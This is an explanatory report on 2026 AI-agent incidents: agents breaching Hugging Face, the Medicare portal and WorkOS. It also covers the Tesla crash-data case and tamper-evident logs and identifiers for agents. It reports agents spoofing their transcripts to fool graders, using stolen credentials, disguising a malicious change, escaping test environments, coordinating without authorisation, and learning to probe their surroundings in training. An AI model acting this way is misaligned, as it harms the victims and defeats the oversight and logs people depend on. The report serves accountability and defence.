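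Some of the records were false because agents had developed a way to display one command while running another, in case the scorer read their transcripts. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the displayed command is to print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small experiments like this one, but it could not rule out better-hidden cases.

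OpenAI, by contrast, writes in its report that none of the tampering attempts it observed in training and tests affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may be referring to different logs. METR's finding is more worrying for anyone who wants to use an agent's transcript as evidence, because it means the agent could influence the record of its own actions. A log written by the machine that executes the command, and kept outside the agent's reach, would be much harder to fake.

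There was also far too much text for three people to read, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. METR found these AI analysts often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one of those agents used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless-sounding description, the analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive.

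The analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. Hugging Face also used a language model for its reconstruction, so those details warrant some caution too. However, commands that match an independent log are easier to verify than a summary of an agent's intentions.

### Would OpenAI's production guardrails have caught it?

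OpenAI argues that the guardrails in its commercial products would have identified the incident as unsafe. It had switched off several of them for ExploitGym because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The claim covers three different safeguards, and the quality of the evidence varies between them.

OpenAI's customer products have classifiers that detect and block dangerous hacking work. OpenAI says these would have flagged the agents' output on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is plausible because the benchmark requires working exploits, but an agent that followed the rules would have triggered the same flag. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark. If the classifiers flagged all of 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would make up 3.5% of those flagged. The classifiers would probably have stopped a customer from using ChatGPT in this way, but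 OpenAI's staff could not have used them to identify which agents had left the test.

Another safeguard is the standing instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, these instructions and the rest of the Codex software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. That result concerns prevention, not detection. A hundredfold reduction would also still leave seven of 700 attackers, and in July a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's production systems before hundreds of others joined in within hours.

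The best evidence concerns auto-review, a feature of Codex in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. OpenAI tested it on recorded runs from the incident itself and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. But OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary too, and it reports neither the number of runs nor the false positive rate. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether auto-review distinguishes dangerous actions from harmless ones or just flags a large share of all actions.

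METR's assessment offers little independent support. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope, and the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Its only relevant comment, in a footnote, is that the hacking classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

OpenAI says the monitoring system it introduced after the incident, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR's transcripts make this plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and faking their logs, and many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. However, the report includes no test results for the claim. OpenAI also expanded the system after studying this incident, and a known attack is easier to detect than a new one.

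The production safeguards would probably have produced warnings. It is much less certain that anyone would have acted on them, since OpenAI's staff looked directly at the message board on 27 June and let the test continue.

### What OpenAI changed

Modern language models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can read this text for signs of deception, cheating or sabotage. Before July, OpenAI focused this monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents and paid less attention to research. It has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools.

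Monitoring during training is probably the most important part of this. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack and found that the model probed its surroundings more often as training went on. Some of this probing earned the model a reward, for instance when it broke into a process to complete a task that the normal tools did not allow. The more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also increased sharply. Monitoring that started after training would have found these habits only once the model had learned them.

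OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the run, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

A rule like this is workable only if false alarms are rare. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents in a day and the monitor wrongly raises its most severe alert for one in a thousand. Staff would get 20 false pages a day, which would take ten hours to handle at half an hour each. They would soon start to dismiss alerts quickly, which is the habit the rule is meant to prevent.

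The third change is to bring incident response together under one plan. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later came to see the models' resort to unintended strategies as the cause. A security team asks how an intruder got in and closes the gap, as OpenAI's did on 5 July, while a researcher who studies model behaviour might ask why the agents were trying to get in. Both would need to see cases like this one and the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June.

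The plan will therefore define which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and which teams must take part. It will also specify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every test of a given kind at once. It is also adding decoys that should trigger an alarm if an agent touches them, and automatic checks that the alarms still work.

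Some of this was still in development when OpenAI published its plan in August. In October 2026, METR reported finding gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

Written reasoning also has limits as evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in monitoring it alongside other safeguards, but warns that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may not remain possible. Developers can make it less reliable by penalising a model for writing down a plan to cheat, because the model may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning. The investigators were lucky that the agents in July, which took great trouble to disguise their actions, showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning.

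The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker signal. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. If agents stop writing down their plans, investigators of a future intrusion will have to guess at the motive from commands and network records, as Hugging Face did, even when they work for the company that runs the agents.

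## The Medicare portal and WorkOS incidents: tracing an agent's actions to its operator

Hugging Face found out whose agents had broken into its systems only after OpenAI contacted it and the two companies compared evidence. In two more incidents in 2026, the victim also learned who was responsible only because the agent's operator came forward.

### A question about skin medicines

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and has a public website for Medicare statistics. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model on research questions. One question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models are supposed to answer such questions from published figures. The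 experimental model had trouble finding those figures.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. Other reports date the breach to 18 June, which is also correct because it was still 18 June in California and in UTC, the time standard that many servers use for their logs.

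OpenAI has given two accounts of what the agent took, and they differ on credentials. In an email to Services Australia on 10 September, OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It said it had found "no evidence" that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. In the text Gibson reproduces, OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, along with internal files and aggregate statistics.

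The Australian account is close to the second of these. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, officials said the agent had accessed public and non-public files and written files to an internal server. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Both sides agree that the agent entered non-public parts of the system and wrote to it, and neither has found that it read anyone's medical records.

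The change over credentials matters because an agency that believed the September email would have seen no need to change any passwords.

### Finding the record and reporting it

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach, and the news then took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had records of the run but had not found the breach in them |
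| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew of the breach but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours | The email sat unread in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia checked that the flaw was real |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | The news travelled to the prime minister's office and national cyber officials |

The first delay was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI searched "billions" of old training and evaluation runs only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so for about a month nobody was looking. The search probably took three weeks or less. An alert during the run could have prevented the whole delay. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current monitoring would have detected the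 activity and paged staff. OpenAI made a similar claim about the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders can't easily check either one. Services Australia might have noticed the commands on its own server, but the timeline lists no alert there before the email.

OpenAI chose the second delay. It said it needed time to investigate and wanted to give the government a full account, though it conceded that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner". The excuse is weak, because after 29 days the account was still wrong or incomplete about credentials. A two-line warning on 12 August, naming the server and the hour of the breach, would have let Services Australia start fixing the flaw a month earlier. In the meantime, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

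If a legal reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, it would shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting. It could lengthen the delay before discovery, because companies may avoid rereading old logs if they would have to report any incidents they found. OpenAI's review was voluntary. A reporting duty therefore seems to need a monitoring duty alongside it.

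OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a separate rapid review and released its 18 recommendations on 10 November. The government accepted them all but did not release the findings that day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and the review also called for options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The full report, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, also examines the government's part in the delay, with chapters on how agencies escalate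 incidents and share information.

ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that could fine companies. Its standards would cover rapid notification of incidents and security controls throughout a model's development. Legislation is expected in 2027. It is still unclear whether the June breach broke any existing Australian law.

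### The WorkOS intrusion

WorkOS sells software that companies use to let their customers and employees sign in. On 25 October 2026, an AI agent reached an internal tool that WorkOS's sales staff use to look up accounts. On 30 October it copied records in bulk, including contact details, account histories and summaries of sales calls and support conversations. After the copying had ended, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. Staff traced the queries to the tool and took it off the public internet the same day.

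WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) names four gaps in the tool's protections:

- **Public network exposure:** anyone on the internet could send requests to a tool meant only for staff.
- **Weak credentials:** the live tool accepted a predictable credential intended for developers' own machines.
- **Missing rate limits:** nothing slowed the agent down once it had signed in.
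- **Telemetry and detection gaps:** monitoring did not pick up the activity soon enough.

A rate limit would have slowed the copying on 30 October but might not have affected the first visit on 25 October. An alert for any use of the development credential on the live tool could have caught that visit. Nobody should use the credential there, so even one use would justify waking somebody up. However, a company that knew the live tool accepted this credential would have removed it instead of setting an alert.

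WorkOS could tell what kind of attacker it had, but not who it was. Its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, said the intruder had used an AI-assisted hacking framework. The bulletin linked to reports of hacking groups using one such framework, ARTEX, and warned customers to watch for fraudulent messages based on the stolen details. A customer reading it would reasonably have suspected criminals.

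Then a security researcher contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been using ARTEX to run hacking benchmarks when the agent escaped its test environment. WorkOS asked for evidence, and the researcher supplied details of the requests, their times and files the activity had left behind. WorkOS's security team and an independent forensics firm compared these with the company's logs and confirmed the claim by 5 November.

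This kind of match can be very strong evidence. Suppose the researcher supplied the exact second of ten requests, and any given second had a 5% chance of containing such a request. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them would match by luck is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Requests from the bulk copying would be much weaker evidence than a few isolated ones, because there may have been one in almost every second. An impostor couldn't have taken the times from the first bulletin, since the only date it gave was 30 October.

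The match shows who sent the requests, but not what happened to the data afterwards. WorkOS says the researcher confirmed deleting the data and never sharing it, but WorkOS could not verify this from its own logs.

### What each side's log contains

The victim's log records the source and content of a request and the credential it used. The operator's log can record the task, the model and the site the agent contacted, so the operator can search it for the victim's name, as OpenAI did in August. The victim has no similar way to search for the operator.

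A network address often leads only to a cloud company or a shared gateway. The cloud company may know which customer was using the address, but it usually won't tell an outsider without a legal order. Credentials don't always help either. The Medicare agent used none, and the credential used at WorkOS was a default that identified nobody.

OpenAI's review also turned up activity at three other Australian sites. Its statement does not discuss their logs, but its description of how the agents got their data suggests how little those logs would reveal about the operator:

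| Site | How the agents got data | What the site's log would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | A public mapping tool that supplies credentials to visitors' browsers | A credential of the kind any visitor receives |
| Victorian Department of Health | An access key that somebody had left exposed | The key's rightful owner |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Other companies' browsing and download services | The address of one of those services |

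The second row is the most troubling, because an investigator might blame the person whose key it was.

Connecting the two sides requires a value that appears in both logs and in few other records. In the invented example below, an agent run by an AI lab sends a command to a statistics website. The lab signs its agent's requests in the first pair of entries but not in the second.

| Field | Website, signed | Lab, signed | Website, unsigned | Lab, unsigned |
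|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 18:22:41 | 18:22:41 | 18:22:41 | Run from 17:50 to 19:10 |
| Address | Shared cloud gateway | Shared cloud gateway | Shared cloud gateway | Not recorded |
| Request | Full text | Hash of the same text | Full text | "Queried statistics site" |
| Agent identifier | 7f3a, from the lab | 7f3a | None | 7f3a |
| Request number | 90215 | 90215 | None | None |
| Signature | Valid under the lab's public key | Made by the lab's gateway | None | None |
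| Task and model | Unknown | Medicine spending; test model 12 | Unknown | Medicine spending; test model 12 |

With the first pair, the website can contact the lab, quote request 90215 and get an answer in minutes. With the second, it doesn't know which lab to contact, and even if it guessed correctly, the lab could not confirm that its agent had sent this command. If the website receives 30 requests a minute through the shared gateway, 2,400 arrived during the lab's 80-minute run, and the lab's entry fits all of them equally well.

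WorkOS and the researcher could trace the agent's actions without an identifier because the researcher had kept exact times and request details. But WorkOS could compare them only after the researcher came forward.

### Identifiers, delegation records and signatures

An agent identifier is a code attached to an agent's requests, like the number plate on a car. *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running instance of a system, such as one chat session, its own identifier, and making information about the system available to the people who deal with it. One reason it gives is that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident. An identifier for each instance also helps the operator find the run involved, since the label "an OpenAI agent" is of little use to a company searching billions of runs.

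The identifier leads to an agent, but somebody also has to answer for what the agent did. A delegation record shows who gave an agent its task, what the agent may do and until when. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from a person to the organisation operating the agent, then to the main agent, any helper agents it starts and finally the tool or website. Permissions should only shrink along this chain. If a manager lets an agent read sales figures, a helper agent can be allowed to read some of those figures but not to change them. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated and open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

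In the Medicare case, the question about skin medicines came from a collection of training tasks, not from a customer, so the chain would have to start with whoever at OpenAI approved the run. A record that limited the run to reading published statistics would have made it obvious that writing a file on the server was outside the agent's task. It would not have stopped the agent, because the server ran commands from anyone without checking permissions.

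Anyone can type an identifier into a request, so the receiving site also needs proof that it is genuine. Request signing uses the same kind of key pair as model signing. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, defines a format for web requests, and a lab could use it like this:

1. The lab publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key on a gateway that all its agents' traffic passes through.
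2. For each request, the gateway adds the agent's identifier, the time and a number it will never use again. It signs these together with the destination and a hash of the content.
3. The website checks the signature against the lab's public key and stores both in its log.
4. If something goes wrong, the website sends the lab the signed entry. The lab looks up the identifier and finds the task, the model and the delegation record.

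The gateway should sign requests instead of the agent, because an agent with the private key could sign them under another agent's identifier. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had developed a way to fake their own transcripts.

A valid signature shows that a request came from the lab's gateway, but not that the agent had permission to make it. Surapani and colleagues stress this difference between authentication, which verifies who is making a request, and authorization, which determines whether they are allowed to make it.

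### Objections to identifiers

Identifiers work only for operators who choose to use them, and a criminal running ARTEX will not. Chan and colleagues respond that the parties dealing with agents could give operators reasons to adopt identifiers. A bank, for instance, could refuse transactions from agents that have none. This should work where the other party can do without the agents it turns away. It works less well for a public statistics website, which is meant to serve anonymous visitors and can't always distinguish an agent from a person.

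The objection also matters less for accidents than for crimes. Both operators were willing to admit responsibility, so they might well have been willing to sign their agents' requests. Signing might not have worked in both cases, though. OpenAI had given its research agents access to the live internet, so their traffic could have gone through a signing gateway, but the researcher's agent at WorkOS was outside its test environment, where its requests might have bypassed any gateway.

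An attacker can also copy a plain identifier to make someone else's agent look guilty, which is arguably worse than having no identifier. Signing mostly solves this, because a signature copied from one request isn't valid for a different one, and a site that stores recent request numbers will reject an exact repeat. But as with model signing, a signature proves only that the signer had the private key, so anyone who steals the key can sign as the lab until the lab withdraws it.

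Privacy is a harder problem. If someone's personal agent carried the same identifier everywhere, a pharmacy, a newspaper and a debt adviser could combine their logs and learn a great deal about that person. A separate identifier for each session, as Chan and colleagues propose, would reveal much less, and the operator could go further by issuing a new one for every site. Only the operator could then link an identifier to a customer, and it could keep that link private unless there was an incident. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, also from 2024, Chan and a different group of colleagues discuss less and more intrusive versions of identifiers and activity logs, and their implications for privacy.

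However, if an agent's identifier changes at each visit, a website's owner can't tell that the same agent has returned for a fifth time to try to get past an access restriction. The owner has to rely on the agent's operator to notice, and in June OpenAI did not. The operator's list linking identifiers to customers would also be a valuable target for thieves.

Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where AI systems can have a large effect on the world, such as by making financial transactions or contacting people. That standard seems sensible for customers' agents, but it would probably have exempted the Medicare agent, whose task was to look up a statistic. Developers' own training and test runs may need a stricter rule because they can involve unreleased models with fewer safeguards, as the Medicare run did, and a run like that has no customer whose privacy an identifier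 could expose.

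## Benavides v. Tesla: logs as evidence and how to make tampering detectable

OpenAI and the researcher behind the WorkOS intrusion both came forward with their records, but Tesla said it didn't have the data from a fatal crash in Florida. The victims' lawyers had to recover it from the wrecked car's computer.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in his Tesla Model S. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and also sued Tesla.

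In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the car defective and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Jurors set total compensation at $129 million, according to Hoodline (2026), and Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. They added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which had refused to settle for $60 million, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). The judge refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. According to Electrek, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation.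 The appeal was still pending that summer.

### The missing crash file

Electrek (2025) reports that within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its camera video, sensor readings and internal messages into a single file, sent it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* says that this was standard practice at the time. Deleting the car's copy saves space, but it can leave the manufacturer with the only working copy of evidence against itself.

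*Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) uses court filings, depositions and interviews to reconstruct what Tesla's side said about the data and what emerged later.

| What Tesla's side said | What emerged later |
|---|---|
| In June 2019, a service technician told police that the data on the car's Autopilot computer were corrupted | An outside expert recovered the data from the same computer |
| The technician declared under penalty of perjury that he had not received or powered up the computer that day | He testified that he had not reviewed the declaration carefully, and that he had taken no steps to protect the data before powering up the computer |
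| Tesla had received video from only one of the car's eight cameras | Tesla's Autopilot manager testified that the company receives either the whole package or nothing |
| Tesla's lawyers wrote that the data sent to the company did not include the crash video or the "snapshot" (the crash file) | The car had logged both the upload and Tesla's confirmation of receipt |

The police had kept the computer in storage for about five years. The victims' lawyers hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who takes Tesla computers apart in his spare time. He read the memory chips directly instead of using Tesla's software. Tesla representatives attended, and a forensic specialist checked each step and copied the contents for every party. Greentheonly found the key data, which the car had marked for deletion, within minutes, according to the Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025).

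The lawyers were lucky that any of the deleted data survived. Deleting a file normally removes only the computer's record of where the file is, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' crash expert, told Kushner that overwriting began as soon as the technician plugged the computer in. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) quotes the safety engineer Philip Koopman advising anyone involved in a serious Tesla crash to make sure that nobody touches the computer.

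### What the data showed

By the time of the trial, the two sides agreed on most of what the car had recorded. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists these facts among others:

- The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It gave McGee no warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes.
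- Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, with a visual alert but no stated cause.
- McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake.
- In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. He often got it back by shifting into Park and then into Drive.

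The data were bad for both McGee and Tesla. They also show that Tesla logged McGee's misuse of Autopilot but failed to significantly restrict his access to it.

The logs did not settle the main technical dispute. Tesla argued that pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes, and the plaintiffs disagreed. Moore never concluded that the brakes should have engaged, and a Tesla representative testified that in 2019 they were not designed to act in a T-junction crash. The logs could establish what the car detected and did, but to decide whether it should have done more, the jury had to consider how Tesla had designed and marketed the system.

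### Lost or hidden?

It is much less certain that Tesla hid the file. *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car* (Bolado, 2025) reported that Moore told jurors the company had deleted the data. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding evidence and misdirecting the police. Tesla said that it could not find the data and had not intentionally suppressed them. Its Autopilot manager testified that somebody at Tesla had most plausibly deleted the file, but probably in a large batch.

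The evidence that Tesla received the file and later denied having it is very strong. The evidence of a deliberate cover-up is weaker, because a careless clean-up followed by a careless search could have left the same traces. The technician's inaccurate declaration makes that explanation harder to accept but doesn't rule it out.

The verdict doesn't settle the question either. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) says the judge found the company's handling of the data too loosely connected to the victims' injuries to support punitive damages. Tesla argues that the jury should not have heard the evidence about the data at all.

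Companies can also face false accusations of this kind. In a lawsuit over a 2021 crash near Houston, the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that Tesla had probably deleted Autopilot data, but learned during the case that it had not, according to a correction to Kushner's article. A company with a verifiable history of its records could have answered the allegation immediately.

### The recorders that vehicle rules require

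Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, accelerator and brake data around a crash. US rules do not require carmakers to install one, but carmakers that do must ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available. These rules do not cover video, so they would not have given the Florida police a way to read Tesla's much richer crash file.

UN Regulation 157 goes further for systems that do the driving within a motorway lane. It requires a separate recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre, and when the driver overrides it. Investigators must be able to read the recorder through a standard connection, and the manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation.

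The regulation does not apply to driver assistance like McGee's Autopilot, where the driver is still responsible for watching the road. With a recorder of this kind, police would have known within weeks when Autopilot shut down. But the recorder stores events instead of camera images, so it would not have shown that the car had detected the Tahoe.

### A chain of three entries

Physical protection helps when the log is inside a car. When a company keeps the log on its own servers, outsiders need a way to check that nobody has rewritten it. In a hash chain, each entry includes the previous entry's hash, and the program computes the new entry's hash from that hash and the new entry's text. The invented chain below uses four-character hashes, but real hashes usually have 64 characters.

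| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:14:02, driver assistance on | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 21:14:31, stop sign detected, no warning given | 7c1e | b093 |
| 3 | 21:14:36, airbag deployed | b093 | 52fa |

Suppose an employee wants to remove the stop sign.

1. The employee changes entry 2 to "no stop sign detected". When anyone recomputes its hash, the result is now 1d68.
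2. Entry 3 still contains b093, so a program that works through the chain reports a mismatch.
3. To hide this, the employee writes 1d68 into entry 3. That changes entry 3's own hash from 52fa to e907.
4. All three entries now agree with one another, and no test of the log by itself can reveal the edit. Somebody who wrote down 52fa beforehand will see that the chain now ends in a different hash.

A modern computer can rebuild a hash chain of a million entries in seconds. A chain kept only inside the company therefore protects well against accidents and clumsy edits, but only weakly against tampering by the company itself.

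### Proving one entry among a million

To check an early entry against the last hash of a chain, an investigator has to work through every entry in between. That is slow, and it may expose records that have nothing to do with the case. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The program hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains.

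A million entries need 20 rounds, because doubling 1 twenty times gives 1,048,576. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the log's owner supplies the entry and the 20 hashes the program joined to it, one per round. The investigator repeats the 20 calculations and compares the result with the root. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes. A carmaker could use such a proof to authenticate the entry about a stop sign without revealing where else the driver had been that month.

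### Depositing the hash with an outsider

Both methods need somebody outside the company, such as an auditor or a timestamping service, to hold the latest hash or root. The company can hand over this 32-byte value without revealing anything useful about the log. It has to do so regularly, because an insider can still rewrite, without detection, whatever was logged after the last handover.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider a hash chain on storage that allows no overwriting to be enough for internal audits. A timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheapest and simplest for two companies that have already agreed on an auditor. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties that never agreed on whom to trust. The victims of a road accident are in roughly that position, though a regulator could name the depository for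 everyone.

If McGee's car had sent a hash of its crash file to a regulator that night, Tesla could hardly have claimed the file didn't exist, and the lawyers could have checked the recovered copy against the hash. But nobody can rebuild a deleted file from its hash, so somebody still has to keep the data. Courts can order a company to preserve data, as one did with ChatGPT logs.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

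Bindschaedler and colleagues combined the three techniques in a recorder for AI agents. Each event has eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the safety rules that checked it, with their verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and tool results the agent had drawn on
- the versions of the software
- whoever delegated the task, and how much authority they gave

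The chain contains hashes and a few details such as the time and the tool's name. The recorder encrypts the full content separately, with a different key for each event, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive just three keys. After every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree, combines its root with the previous one and puts the result on a blockchain.

On simulated work, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the program was preparing a deposit, which a live system could do in the background. At the prices the team assumed, deposits for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

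The team then tampered with a log of 10,000 events in ten places and counted how often each version of the recorder detected it.

| Tampering | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With outside deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two different histories | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

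The chain missed changes to the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. The bottom row is the most important because it covers an insider who edits an entry and then rebuilds the chain, as in the three-entry example. The rebuilt chain is internally consistent, and only the version with outside deposits detected the change.

The perfect scores mostly confirm that the program implements the mathematics correctly. They are weak evidence of how it would perform in a real dispute, because the team simulated the tampering and did not test cheaper kinds of deposit for comparison. The team measured speed on real coding agents, but with only 38 events.

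The eight-part format also made searches more precise. In one simulated incident, a text search of the ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. Searching the right field in the eight-part log returned just that entry. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the questions, so an investigator with an unexpected question might do worse.

### Records that never reach the log

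These methods protect a log's integrity (nobody has changed its contents) but do not establish its completeness (it contains everything it should). Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an agent acts without going through the recorder, the chain will have no gap, because the action was never part of it.

These methods also don't guarantee that an entry is true. Like the signature on a model file, a valid hash shows only that the content has not changed since somebody vouched for it. A faulty sensor can cause the log to record "no stop sign" when there was one, and the hash chain will still be valid. An intruder who takes over the machine can also add false entries from then on.

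Records can also vanish without any attacker. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system in which separate programs propose, approve, carry out and audit an agent's actions. When the actions ran one after another, the log captured all of them. When several programs wrote to it at once, records disappeared:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
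| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing stopped the losses by making each program wait its turn and confirm that its record had reached the disk. Each write then took about 4.5 times as long. The tests also left 12 damaged lines, which the software that read the log skipped without reporting them, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them. A company that tested such a log only under light use would have found nothing wrong.

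A hash chain might not expose these losses. If a record disappears before it joins the chain, the entries on either side still match. The Agent Flight Recorder puts simultaneous events into a single queue, which should prevent this fault.

The best way to check that a log is complete is probably to compare it with a second log kept by someone else. Tesla could not sustain its denial because the car had its own record of the upload, and METR estimated the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts by comparing them with the agents' message board. For future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using secure hardware to prove to outsiders that every tool call passes through an unmodified recorder. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, though they do not claim it would make the log complete.

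Even a complete and truthful log may not explain a decision. The car's data did not show why Autopilot shut down. The Agent Flight Recorder omits a model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between models and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it. In the Hugging Face case, however, METR's main evidence of what the agents were trying to do was their reasoning.

### Logging the decisions people make

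Tesla's manual said that Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it elsewhere, including on Card Sound Road. Much of the plaintiffs' case rested on Tesla's choice to allow this. Tesla had made that choice before McGee bought the car, so no log in the car could have shown the reasons for it.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording such choices in the same tamper-evident log as the technical events. Software would add entries for training runs, test results, releases and changes of settings. People would add approvals, waivers of normal safeguards, and formal statements, such as a statement that a dataset is properly licensed. Each entry made by a person would record who is responsible, the reason and any limits, such as an end date or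 a group of users.

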